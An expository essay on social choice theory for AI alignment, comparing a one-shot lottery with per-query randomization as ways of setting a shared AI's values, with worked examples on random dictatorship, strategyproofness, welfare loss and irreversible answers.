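# One-shot lotteries versus per-query randomization in choosing an AI's values

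## What does it mean to choose an AI's values by lot?

Choosing an AI's values by lot means using a random draw to decide whose views the AI follows when its users disagree. The idea comes from social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy that studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Theorists in the field have written about such lotteries since around 1970, mostly with elections in mind. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, have since borrowed their results because a system with many users cannot satisfy all of their wishes at once.

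The draw can happen once, before the AI is deployed, and fix its values permanently, or it can happen again for each question the AI receives, so that each view determines a share of the answers. Both methods start from the same probabilities, and they share a serious defect.

### The people and the policies

A *shared AI* is one AI system whose behavior affects many people who disagree about how it should behave. Its *principals* are the people whose preferences count in setting its values. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models the situation as a robot that acts on behalf of several humans. Each human has a private reward function, a numerical score of how good each state of the world is for her. The robot tries to maximize some combination of these scores, such as their sum or the score of the worst-off person, but has to infer them from what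 the humans do. With one human, the game is cooperative because the robot and the human share a goal. It stops being cooperative when there are several humans, because each wants her own score to be high and so may have a reason to mislead the robot about her preferences.

Here, the principals choose an AI's values by choosing a *policy*, a rule for what the AI does in each situation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions, so a policy can involve chance. A *stochastic policy* gives each possible response a probability instead of always choosing the same one. Developers already configure language models to respond stochastically, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse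 Human Feedback*.

Suppose 100 principals share an AI that keeps receiving one contested kind of question, such as how to fast for ten days. The AI could answer plainly (policy A), answer with a warning (policy B) or decline (policy C). From best to worst, 45 of the principals rank the policies A, B, C, and 20 rank them C, B, A. The other 35 rank them B, A, C, because they would rather see a plain answer than a refusal.

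### One set of probabilities, two uses

In social choice theory, a *lottery* assigns a probability to each option, with the probabilities adding up to one. The simplest way to get one from people's preferences is *random dictatorship*, which draws one principal at random and does what that principal most prefers. Zeckhauser (1973) describes this rule in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*. Each voter writes a name on a ballot, the ballots go into a revolving drum, and the name on the ballot drawn wins. If every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, an option's probability is its share of first choices. For the 100 principals, the probabilities are 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.20 for C.

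A *one-shot lottery* uses these numbers for a single draw, and the result holds for all later interactions. With probability 0.45, the AI will always answer this kind of question plainly, and in that case the 55 principals who wanted something else never get it. *Per-query randomization* makes an independent draw for every question. Over 1,000 questions, the AI would give about 450 plain answers, 350 answers with a warning and 200 refusals, though the number of plain answers would typically vary by about 16 in either direction. The long-run pattern is called the *proportional mixture*, in which each view determines a share of answers equal to its probability.

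One-shot lotteries and per-query randomization differ in their *unit of randomization*, the stretch of behavior that one draw governs. In a one-shot lottery the unit is the model's whole lifetime, and in per-query randomization it is a single answer. It can also be a step within a task, a whole task, or all of the model's behavior with one user or on one topic.

Social choice theorists have long let a lottery stand for either a single random draw or repeated choices in fixed proportions. Aziz (2020), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, describes three fair ways to choose between two outcomes when two people have opposite preferences. They can toss a coin, give each outcome half the time if the outcomes are divisible, or let each outcome occur equally often if the decision will come up repeatedly. Aziz treats the three as mathematically equivalent,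 because the chance, the share of time and the frequency are all one half. For a vote on which genres of music a radio station plays, dividing the time makes much more sense than tossing a coin. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, also allows lotteries to stand for shares of time or money.

A theorem about lotteries also applies to mixtures, provided that it depends only on the numbers. People, however, may care about more than the numbers. Aziz mentions that many people are naturally averse to settling important decisions by coin toss, and suggests that the approach may be especially useful for sharing time and budgets. The one-shot lottery is the kind of coin toss these people dislike. Per-query randomization is harder to classify, because it looks like a frequency to anyone who sees thousands of answers but like a coin toss to someone who asked one question and got a refusal.

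*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which drawing a person once and drawing a person for each query have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare. Comparing expected effects is a way of judging a lottery *ex ante*, or before the draw, by people's chances. A lottery can also be judged *ex post*, or after the draw, by what people actually get.

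Even when nobody disputes the facts, the two judgments can differ, as they will in the AI case. Zeckhauser gives the example of two cautious people, each with $10,000 in the bank, who are forced to bet it all on a coin flip. Afterwards one has $20,000 and the other has nothing. That result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. But before the flip both would have preferred to keep their savings, so the gamble was not Pareto optimal.

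### Why anyone would use chance

One reason for choosing by lot is even-handedness. If two people want opposite things, any rule without chance has to favor one of the people or one of the outcomes, while a fair coin favors neither. Conitzer and colleagues similarly argue that any single answer a language model gives to a controversial question will leave out considerations on one side, so fairness may count against always giving the same answer.

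The other reason is honesty, which has driven most of the theory. AI developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's responses and training pushes the model toward what they favored. People who care about the result can misreport their ratings to influence it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three evaluators score a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer averages the scores and she reports honestly, the result is 5. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wanted.

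Kleine Buening and colleagues analyzed two recent methods for training on feedback from people with diverse preferences and proved that neither is *strategyproof*, so raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For one method, they also showed that a single strategic rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their construction, one rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature of the responses that matters to nobody, which gives her more influence over the outcome than reporting her real preferences would. This is a worst case, and the proof does not establish how often real raters behave this way.

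Ordinary voting has the same problem. Suppose the 100 principals vote and the policy with the most first choices wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 45 votes. But the 20 who want a refusal rank B second and A last. If eleven of them falsely list B as their first choice instead of C, B wins by 46 to 45, and all 20 get their second choice instead of their last.

A cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem. If a rule picks a single option from ranked ballots without using chance, then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences, or one fixed person always gets her favorite among the possible outcomes, or at most two options can ever win. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved this result, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

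Fickinger and colleagues extended the result to a robot that learns from several humans' demonstrations. It holds there when the humans gain or lose little during the demonstrations compared with what they gain or lose from the robot's later behavior, as is likely for an AI that people train briefly and then use for a long time.

### What chance can buy

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only to rules without chance, so it does not apply to random dictatorship, where one principal's report is drawn at random. A principal's report matters only if it is drawn, and the AI then does whatever that report ranks first. She therefore does best by ranking first what she really wants, and she does not need to know anything about the other 99 principals.

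Suppose one of the 20 values a refusal (C) at 1, a warning (B) at 0.9 and a plain answer at 0. If she writes B instead of C, the probability of C falls from 0.20 to 0.19 and that of B rises from 0.35 to 0.36, so she loses 0.01 and gains 0.009. The lie that helped her under ordinary voting now leaves her slightly worse off, and it would leave her worse off whatever the others wrote. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that honesty stays optimal even when the ballots have unequal chances of being drawn and the participants do not know those chances, as long as the chances do not depend on the reports.

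Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered every scheme that turns ranked ballots, with no ties allowed, into a lottery. His standard for honesty was that a false ballot must never give a voter a higher expected value, whatever numerical values she attaches to the options, as long as they fit her true ranking. He proved that any scheme that meets this standard is a probability mixture of *unilateral* schemes, in which only one voter's ballot affects the outcome, and *duple* schemes, which restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options.

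Random dictatorship mixes unilateral schemes. Gibbard's example of a mixture of duple schemes is to draw two options at random and let the majority choose between them. Among the 100 principals, B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20, while A beats C by 80 to 20. Each pair is drawn with probability 1/3, so B is chosen with probability 2/3, A with probability 1/3, and C never. This scheme looks rather attractive, and it is just as strategyproof as random dictatorship.

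The problem appears when one of the options is bad. Suppose we add a policy D, a plain answer full of typing errors, which every principal ranks immediately below A. There are now six possible pairs, and if C and D are drawn, D wins 80 to 20. The AI would therefore give the error-filled answer with probability 1/6, even though all 100 principals prefer A.

Gibbard drew two corollaries that concern exactly this kind of waste, both for cases with at least three options.

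- Suppose a strategyproof scheme never gives any probability to an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Gibbard calls this being Pareto optimal ex post, and it rules out the botched answer. Then the scheme must be a mixture of dictatorships, which is to say a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances. He credits this result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.
- Suppose the scheme also never yields a lottery when everyone would prefer some other lottery. This is Pareto optimality ex ante. Then the scheme must be a plain dictatorship, with one fixed person deciding every time.

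Anyone who wants honest reports, an equal say for all, and no outcome that everyone rejects must therefore choose by lot, and accept that everyone may sometimes agree that something else would be better.

Gibbard saw his theorem as a negative result. He introduced the drum and the hat as "unattractive examples" and judged any mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Brandt sees the theorem as much more positive than the one for rules without chance, because a random dictatorship with equal chances is fair in a way that a fixed dictatorship is not, and because economists already use random dictatorships widely to assign objects to people. He also calls Gibbard's standard of honesty rather strong, since a scheme can fail it over some contrived and highly unlikely set of values. Weaker standards admit other rules, including maximal lotteries,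 which are probability distributions that no other distribution beats in expected pairwise majority comparison.

I would not expect either man's verdict to settle the matter for AI, where the same decision comes up millions of times.

### The compromise that the lottery misses

A numerical example illustrates the ex ante corollary. Rankings don't show how much a group minds getting its second choice, so in this example each group assigns the three policies values between 0 and 1. Both outer groups value a warning nearly as much as their favorite policy, and the middle group cares a lot about the warning.

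| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Expected value under random dictatorship | Value if the AI always does B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who want A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.765 | 0.9 |
| 35 who want B | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.395 | 1 |
| 20 who want C | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.515 | 0.9 |

For the 45 principals, the lottery is worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.765, and the other rows are calculated the same way. All 100 principals would do better if the AI always answered with a warning. Their average is about 0.59 under random dictatorship and 0.935 under this compromise.

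Drawing more often does not help. The fifth column shows each person's prospects before the draw under the one-shot lottery, and roughly what each person gets per answer, averaged over many answers, under per-query randomization. With per-query randomization, the 45 put up with refusals and the 20 put up with plain answers, and both groups would rather have B.

People can prefer the compromise even when their values are less lopsided than these. If a member of the group of 45 assigns a warning a value of *b*, the lottery gives her an expected value of 0.45 + 0.35*b* and the compromise gives her *b*, so she prefers the compromise whenever *b* is above about 0.69. For a member of the group of 20, the threshold is about 0.31. Gibbard's proof uses the same structure, with two opposed camps and a middle option that each camp values at slightly more than its own chance of winning.

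How much welfare is lost in practice is less clear. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that for any fraction of the optimum, however small, some pattern of preferences will push total welfare under random dictatorship down to that fraction. The worst cases arise when a small group feels very strongly about something and a large majority leans weakly the other way. They then estimated real people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses, and in all four the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. This is somewhat reassuring, but each decision in their model is a choice between two responses, so their estimates leave out any welfare lost by passing over a third answer that falls between the other two, as B does.

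Asking people for their values as well as their rankings, so that the rule can pick B when the numbers favor it, does not solve the problem. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) reports a 1980 result by the economist Aanund Hylland, who allowed voters to have numerical values. He still found that only random dictatorships give every voter a best strategy regardless of what others do, always adopt a unanimous favorite and never adopt a unanimous last choice.

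Börgers and Smith get the compromise back by giving up part of that demand. Their mechanism adopts a compromise if every voter agrees that it is preferable to random dictatorship, and otherwise the draw goes ahead. A voter's best move then depends on what she believes about the others. One of the 45 who expects the ballots to split 45, 35 and 20 should accept B, because B is worth 0.9 to her and the draw is worth 0.765 on average. If she believed that 95 of the 100 had put A first, she should hold out for the draw. She may also guess wrong and agree to a compromise that, given everyone's actual preferences, was worse for her than the lottery. Börgers and Smith show that any alternative to random dictatorship sometimes leaves somebody worse off when judged with everyone's preferences known.

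A rule that uses no chance can also keep people from gaining by lying, but only if their preferences follow a certain pattern. The three policies lie on a line from permissive to cautious, and every principal must like a policy less the further it lies from her favorite in a given direction. The designer can then arrange the 100 first choices along that line and take the middle one, which is B. Nobody can gain by lying, for the same reason that the dissenting evaluator with her 3 could not have moved the median score away from 6. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people may hold any ranking. But a principal who finds warnings patronizing, and ranks the policies A, C, B, already breaks the pattern. A designer can hardly count on everyone's preferences fitting it across the full range of things that people ask an AI to do.

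## When do one draw and many draws give people the same expected result?

A one-shot lottery and per-query randomization give every principal the same expected result if her welfare from each answer does not depend on the other answers and her total welfare is the sum across all answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume both conditions in their model and correctly prove that the number of draws does not change anyone's expected welfare. But people's values may not meet these conditions, and for some kinds of values the two methods give very different expected results.

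### From features to welfare

In the model, an AI receives a stream of queries and chooses between two responses to each. Each response has numerical features, such as how candid and how cautious it is, and each principal has a weight for each feature. A principal values a response at the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it, so her utility is *linear* in the features. For a given query, let α be the first response's features minus the second's, and let θₙ be the weights of principal *n*. Then the weighted sum α·θₙ is how much more she values the first response than the second.

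Suppose the AI can't add a warning when asked about fasting for ten days, so it either answers plainly or refuses. The plain answer scores 1 for candor and 0 for caution, and the refusal scores 0 and 1, so α = (1, −1). A principal with weights (3, 1) values the plain answer at 3 − 1 = 2 more than the refusal, while one with weights (1, 2) values it at 1 less than the refusal.

The AI has weights of its own, θ, and gives the first response with probability σ(α·θ). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*a*) = eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare against an AI that tosses a fair coin between the two responses, so a principal gains α·θₙ × (σ(α·θ) − ½) from a query on average. Averaging over all the queries that the AI will meet, and taking her weights outside the average, leaves what they call the *impact* of the model:

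ψ(θ) = E[α (σ(α·θ) − ½)]

The impact ψ lists, for each feature, how much more of it the AI delivers than a coin-tossing AI would. A principal's welfare is θₙ·ψ, the dot product of her weights and the impact. An AI that answers the fasting question plainly 80% of the time has an impact of 0.3 × (1, −1) = (0.3, −0.3). The principal with weights (3, 1) gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the one with weights (1, 2) gets 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

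Since welfare is proportional to impact, a principal's expected welfare under any random procedure is her weights times the *average* impact of the models it might select (Lemma 1 of the paper). The rest of the equivalence follows from this lemma. Two procedures with the same average impact give every principal the same expected welfare, whatever her weights.

### One lottery, run three ways

Of the 100 principals, 80 prefer a plain answer and 20 prefer a refusal. If random dictatorship draws one principal to decide every query, there is an 80% chance that the AI always answers plainly, with impact (0.5, −0.5), and a 20% chance that it always refuses, with impact (−0.5, 0.5). The expected impact is (0.3, −0.3). If random dictatorship draws a new principal for each query, the AI answers plainly 80% of the time, and its impact is again (0.3, −0.3).

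The same thing happens with many kinds of queries. On each one, the probability of the first response is the chance of drawing a principal who favors it, whether the draw took place a second ago or before the AI's release.

A developer could run either version by training a separate model for each principal and selecting among them at random, which would be clumsy with millions of principals. Theorem 3 of the paper offers a shortcut. One fixed model, whose ordinary randomness in responding does the work of the lottery, can have exactly the same impact. In the fasting example, weights of about (0.69, −0.69) will do, because then α·θ is 1.39 and σ(1.39) is 0.8. Nobody has to draw a principal at all. (The authors derive a related result for ordinary training on pooled human feedback.)

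The impacts that some model can achieve form a convex set, so any average of them lies in the set or on its edge, but the theorem's shortcut works exactly only for points in the interior. For example, if all 100 principals wanted a plain answer, the target would be an AI that never refuses, which no model can match exactly because the logistic function never reaches 1. The function gives 0.999 when α·θ is about 6.9, and getting closer to 1 requires larger weights. Still, for any small ε, some single model gives every principal a fraction 1 − ε of what the lottery would have given her.

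A less obvious drawback is that the compiled model matches the lottery's overall impact but not necessarily its behavior on each query. Suppose that responses differ only in caution, by one unit on half of the queries and by two units on the other half, and that 60 of the 100 principals want more caution. Drawing a principal for each query produces the more cautious response on 60% of both kinds. The compiled model produces it on about 56% of the one-unit queries and 62% of the two-unit queries. The total amount of caution is the same, so nobody with linear values would mind, but the compiled model is no longer quite a proportional mixture.

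### What the average hides

Over 1,000 queries, the 20 who favor a refusal can expect 200 refusals under either method. With a single draw, they get 1,000 refusals with probability 0.2 and none with probability 0.8. The standard deviation, which measures how far results spread around the average, is 1,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 400. With a draw per query, it is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 12.6, and the number of refusals will almost certainly fall between 150 and 250. In general, the standard deviation over *n* queries is √*n* times as large with a single draw as with a draw per query.

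Under a one-shot lottery, the group's total is just as uncertain as each member's. With all three policies and the values assigned earlier, random dictatorship gives the 100 principals an average of about 0.59. Per-query randomization gives them close to that average every year. A one-shot lottery gives them 0.485 if the draw favors plain answers, 0.2 if it favors refusals, and 0.935 if it favors warnings. Everyone prefers the warnings compromise to the lottery, and a one-shot lottery has a 35% chance of settling on it permanently, while per-query randomization never does.

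Only quantities that are averages carry over from before the draw to after it. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example in which the goal is to divide uncertain goods so that nobody prefers another person's portion to her own. One division meets that standard when people compare their prospects, but has only a 0.0099 probability of meeting it once they see what they got. Another fails it before the draw but has a 0.99 probability of meeting it afterwards. Total welfare, by contrast, has the same expected value whether one calculates it before or after the draw.

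The two methods are the same gamble for a person who asks one question and cares only about her own answer. If 1,000 such people use the AI, each faces a 20% chance of a refusal under either method, so no attitude to risk could make her prefer one. The methods differ in whether all the users get the same result. Only someone who asks many questions, or who cares how the AI treats other people, has a reason to prefer one method.

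### Values that depend on the share

Principals presumably do care about the AI's behavior as a whole, in which case the comparison depends on how much they value getting a share *s* of its answers. If getting every answer is worth 1 and getting none is worth 0, a single draw is always worth 0.2 to one of the 20, because those are its only two outcomes. The mixture is worth whatever a one-fifth share is worth to her.

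| Value of a share *s* of the answers | One draw | Draw per query |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| √*s* | 0.2 | about 0.45 |
| *s*² | 0.2 | about 0.04 |
| 1 if *s* is at least a tenth, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | almost 1 |
| 1 if *s* is the whole, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | almost 0 |

The square root describes someone who cares most about the first refusals, perhaps because she wants the AI to show people occasionally that the question is serious. She would rather be certain that the AI will follow her policy a fifth of the time than have a one-in-five chance that it always will. The square describes someone who gets little from a policy that the AI follows only some of the time. She might think of refusal as a standard, which has little value if the AI breaks it four times out of five. The other groups would also prefer a single draw if they valued partial adherence as she does. With squared values,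 a draw per query is worth about 0.20 instead of 0.45 to the largest group, and about 0.12 instead of 0.35 to the middle one. The whole population could therefore agree on which method to use even if they disagreed about everything else.

Social choice theorists have mostly had the square-root case in mind. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) tie people's aversion to risk to how often the group repeats its decision. If the group decides only once, a cautious voter may prefer a sure outcome to a lottery, even if the lottery is better for her on average. They therefore think lotteries suit frequent small choices, such as where coworkers should have lunch each day or which song an internet radio station should play next, and expect them to be highly controversial in a presidential election. A shared AI's answers are frequent, like the lunches, but a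 one-shot lottery settles the values behind all of them in a single draw, which makes the choice more like the election.

Repeating a bet at the same stakes adds risk, however, even when it makes an overall gain more likely. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) describes offering his lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses, which would have given him a more than 99% chance of coming out ahead. Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, must also refuse the series. He would refuse the last toss, which makes the toss before it effectively the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2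 against $1, which would have divided the original stake into small pieces.

Per-query randomization divides a single stake, the AI's behavior over its lifetime, among many draws. With a thousand queries, each draw settles a thousandth of that behavior, whereas a one-shot lottery settles all of it. A cautious principal who prefers many draws is therefore not committing Samuelson's fallacy. However, more traffic reduces the risk only if the principal measures it as a share of all answers. If the AI receives a million queries instead of a thousand, the standard deviation under per-query randomization rises from 12.6 answers to 400, but falls from about 1.3% to 0.04% of the total.

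### Absolute prohibitions

The last row of the table describes someone who thinks the AI must *never* explain how to fast for ten days, with or without a warning. A single draw gives her a 20% chance of complete success. With a draw per query, the chance that all 1,000 answers are refusals is 0.2 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If all three groups held their views this way, they would all want the single draw, because it is certain to satisfy one of them completely, while drawing per query would satisfy nobody.

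However, a number between 0 and 1 may describe her beliefs poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, reasoning by expected utility may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints. If she wants as few forbidden answers as possible, she should expect 800 under either method and be indifferent. If she wants the AI never to give one, she should prefer the single draw, which has an 80% chance of leading to forbidden answers, while the mixture is certain to.

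Philosophers have debated a similar choice in the ethics of risk. Some theories that include strict duties permit an act against a person, such as punishing a suspect, when the chance that he is innocent is small enough. Critics object that such a theory seems to allow each of two such acts but forbid the pair, because the chance of wronging at least one of the two people can be too high. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the duties protect individuals, and that the risk to each person matters rather than the total across people.

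On their view, a principal who objects to plain answers because they wrong the user should consider each user separately. Each user runs the same 80% risk under one draw as under many, so the objection gives her no reason to prefer either. If she objects to the AI being the kind of system that ever gives plain answers, the equal risk to each user doesn't address her objection, and she has good reason to want one draw. She may also reject both because she thinks nobody should gamble with such a thing. Each of these positions is coherent, and a principal's ranking of A, B and C would not show which one she holds.

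### Answers that matter more, or cannot be undone

The calculation of 12.6 also assumed that all queries matter equally. The model can represent unequal stakes by giving queries with more at stake larger differences in their features, and the two methods still give the same expected result. But using many draws reduces the variation in results much less when a few queries carry much of the stakes. Suppose one query in the thousand carries half of everything at stake, so that a single draw decides that half, as in a one-shot lottery. A principal with a 20% chance on each draw then gets a share of the total stakes with a standard deviation of 0.2, about the same as with four equally weighted draws. The standard deviation is 0.4 for a single draw and 0.013 for a thousand equal ones.

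When an answer is irreversible, even the expected results differ. Suppose people keep asking a shared AI to release a confidential document, and 45 of the 100 principals think it should. Under a single draw, the document stays confidential with probability 0.55, however many people ask. With a fresh draw for each request, the probability that it is still confidential after ten requests is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. Even if only one principal favored release, the document would almost certainly be released within a thousand requests, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying confidential.

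The one principal gets her way over the other 99, which is far from a proportional share. The model excludes this case by assuming that each answer can be valued separately. Here, a second release of the same document changes nothing, and a refusal after the first release is worthless. This seems to me the most serious limit on the equivalence, because it does not depend on unusual attitudes to risk. It applies wherever one answer can permanently decide the matter that the other answers concern. In such cases per-query randomization favors whoever wants the irreversible thing done, while a single draw at least keeps each side's chance of getting its way proportional to its number of principals.

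The draws may also be less independent than intended. A developer might store an answer and reuse it for everyone who asks the same question, or use one draw for a whole conversation or for every step of a task. If every pair of draws has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation over 1,000 queries rises from 12.6 to about 42. At that correlation, more queries also can't remove the uncertainty, because the standard deviation of a principal's share stays above 0.04 even after a billion of them. With a correlation of 1, the method is equivalent to a single draw.

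### How much welfare the lottery loses

Where the equivalence holds, per-query randomization has the lottery's defects as well as its merits. Random dictatorship reflects how many people prefer each response but ignores how strongly they feel. Suppose one of 100 principals values the first response at 990 more than the second, and the other 99 each value the second at 1 more than the first. The first response is better in total by 891, but the lottery selects it only 1% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, always giving the first response would gain the group about 446, while random dictatorship loses it about 437.

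Proposition 3 of the paper is that welfare under random dictatorship can fall to any fraction of the optimum, however small. This holds whatever chances the designer assigns to the principals, provided that more than one person's welfare counts and the model has at least two independent dimensions. Choosing different chances doesn't solve the problem, because the designer has to fix them before seeing the reports. In the proof's example, one person's strong feelings and everyone else's opposing ones cancel out in the total, leaving only a small interest that they all share. Nobody's favorite model does much for that interest, so the lottery loses nearly all of the available gain, though the gain was small to begin with.

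The result depends on how one measures welfare. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, also assume linear utilities, but they require every value to be at least zero and every voter's weights to have the same overall size. Under these rules, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to random dictatorship's welfare grows at least in proportion to the number of features and at most in proportion to its cube, regardless of the number of voters or options. They explain the need to cap weights with a case much like the one above, in which a single voter's enormous stake in one feature outweighs everyone else's. Whether to impose such a cap is an ethical question, because it means that nobody's concerns can count for more than anybody else's. The guarantee is also fairly weak, since with only ten features the cube is already 1,000.

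In the four sets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, the lottery did better than the worst case, though its losses varied widely. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices, then compared the optimum with a random dictatorship in which everyone had an equal chance of being picked. They also calculated the average majority margin, the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query. A margin of 0.66 means that, on average, 83% of people are on the majority side.

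| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Loss if all margins and stakes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 34% |
| Responses from a language model | 26.0% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 48% |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 59% |

The last column shows what the lottery would lose if everyone cared equally about every query and the majority were always the same size. This benchmark is one minus the margin, because the lottery sides with the minority in proportion to the minority's size. The actual losses are smaller in all four cases, presumably in part because majorities vary in size and the lottery does best where they are large. The paper describes the losses as limited and explains that the extreme pattern behind Proposition 3 does not arise in these data. That description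 is fair compared with the worst case, but a loss of 42% is hard to call small.

They also observe that people in the kidney and food data mostly agree on which features are good but differ on how much they matter, while people in the other two datasets disagree about whether some features are good or bad. This difference only partly explains the losses, because the loss is larger in the food data than in the language model data. The majority margin tracks the losses better, but there are only four datasets, and one has only 19 participants.

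The average loss is compatible with some people doing badly. Among the 2,387 people who judged language model responses, some were worse off under the lottery than under a coin toss. The rule that maximizes total welfare also left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Across all four sets, welfare varied least from person to person under the lottery when the authors assumed that people choose with little randomness. But those figures compare people under the single compiled model, and do not measure how much a person's welfare would change from one possible draw to the next. A one-shot lottery would impose one participant's ideal model on everyone else, so the low variation is not evidence in its favor.

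### Do people's values fit the model?

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their assumption of linear utility by adding a squared term for each feature. With this term, a further year of life can count for less when a kidney patient already stands to gain many. The term clearly improved predictions only in the kidney data, where accuracy on choices not used for fitting rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. It made predictions worse for food donations and trolley problems. For language model responses, it raised accuracy from 74.5% to 77.3% but did worse on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. When the researchers assumed that the curved utilities were correct, an AI that treated them as linear lost 1.1% of welfare in the kidney case and at most 4.0% in the other cases.

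These results are reassuring, but they concern how people value the features of a single outcome, and participants judged only one pair of outcomes at a time. If a principal's satisfaction follows the square root of her share of the answers, it depends on the whole run of answers, and no list of one response's features can express that, even with squared terms. So the data don't show whether people would rather have a fifth of an AI's behavior or a one-in-five chance of all of it. The estimates for trolley problems also call for some caution, since the linear model predicted only 60.1% of the choices there, and random guessing would predict half.

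The authors acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the features. If the features leave out something people care about, or if training changes how the AI represents its responses internally, the results hold only approximately, and the authors leave measuring the error to future work. They used 15 features for the language model responses because these were easy to interpret, and do not claim that 15 would be enough in practice. They also leave open who should choose the principals' weights in the draw.

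Finally, they assume that the designer knows, at least roughly, which queries the AI will receive, and acknowledge that this may not hold. The choice between one draw and many makes this assumption harder to satisfy. People would soon stop asking an AI that always refuses, but if the AI makes a fresh draw for every answer, they have a reason to ask again, because the probability of five refusals in a row is only 0.0003. The AI would then receive different queries under the two methods, and even the average results would no longer match.

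## Does honest reporting stay the best strategy when the lottery becomes a mixture?

Honest reporting stays the best strategy if each principal's welfare is linear in the policies' shares of the answers, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. Otherwise, it may not be. With per-query randomization over many answers, a principal can predict the mixture almost exactly, so she may want a particular mixture for its own sake. She may then gain by misreporting, even though she would have reported honestly for a single draw.

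In *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) explain why a person's ideal lottery differs from her ideal budget. Her ideal lottery typically puts all the probability on her favorite option, but when the same numbers divide a budget, even someone with a favorite project usually doesn't want the other projects to get nothing. Under per-query randomization, an AI's answers over a year are more like the budget.

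### Ten principals and a share of warnings

Suppose ten principals decide what fraction of a shared AI's answers about fasting should include a warning. Each reports an ideal fraction and prefers results closer to her true ideal. Nine of the reports average 0.8, and the tenth principal wants 0.5.

Suppose one of ten principals wants a warning on half of the AI's answers, and the other nine principals' reported shares add up to 7.2. A one-shot lottery draws one principal and adopts the share that principal reported. Her report matters only if she is drawn, so she should report 0.5. Per-query randomization draws a principal for every answer and adds a warning with the probability that principal reported. Over many answers, the share with warnings approaches the mean of the reports. That mean is (7.2 + 0.5)/10 = 0.77 if she reports honestly and 0.72 if she reports 0, so reporting 0 brings the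 share closer to what she wants.

The numbers here are invented, but the trick is well known from participatory budgeting, where residents propose how to divide public money. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, point out that a voter who wants a 60/40 division can propose 100/0 to pull the mean toward her ideal. She only needs to know which side of her ideal the mean will fall on.

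Wojtowicz and colleagues describe honesty in terms of menus. A rule is strategyproof if each person gets her favorite item from a menu that her own report cannot change. Under the mean, the tenth principal's menu runs from 0.72 to 0.82. Her favorite item is 0.72, but an honest report gets her 0.77. Under a single draw, she chooses which share has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and an honest report gives that chance to her favorite share.

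Her incentive to exaggerate grows with the number of answers. Suppose her loss is the square of the distance between the actual share and 0.5. If the reports average *m*, her expected loss over *n* answers is (1 − 1/*n*)(*m* − 0.5)² + 0.25/*n*. With one answer, the first term is zero, so she gains nothing by lying. With two answers, the incentive is half its limit, and with a thousand it is 99.9%.

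The problem also arises when ballots name a single policy. Of the 100 principals in the earlier example, 45 name plain answers, 35 warnings and 20 refusals. Suppose one of the 20 gets a value of 0.6 if refusals make up at least a tenth of the answers, plus 0.4 times the share of warnings. A single draw sets one policy for every answer, so she names refusals, which would give her 0.6, rather than warnings, which would give her 0.4. With a draw per query, the other 19 ballots already make about 19% of the answers refusals, so she can raise her value from 0.74 to 0.744 by naming warnings instead.

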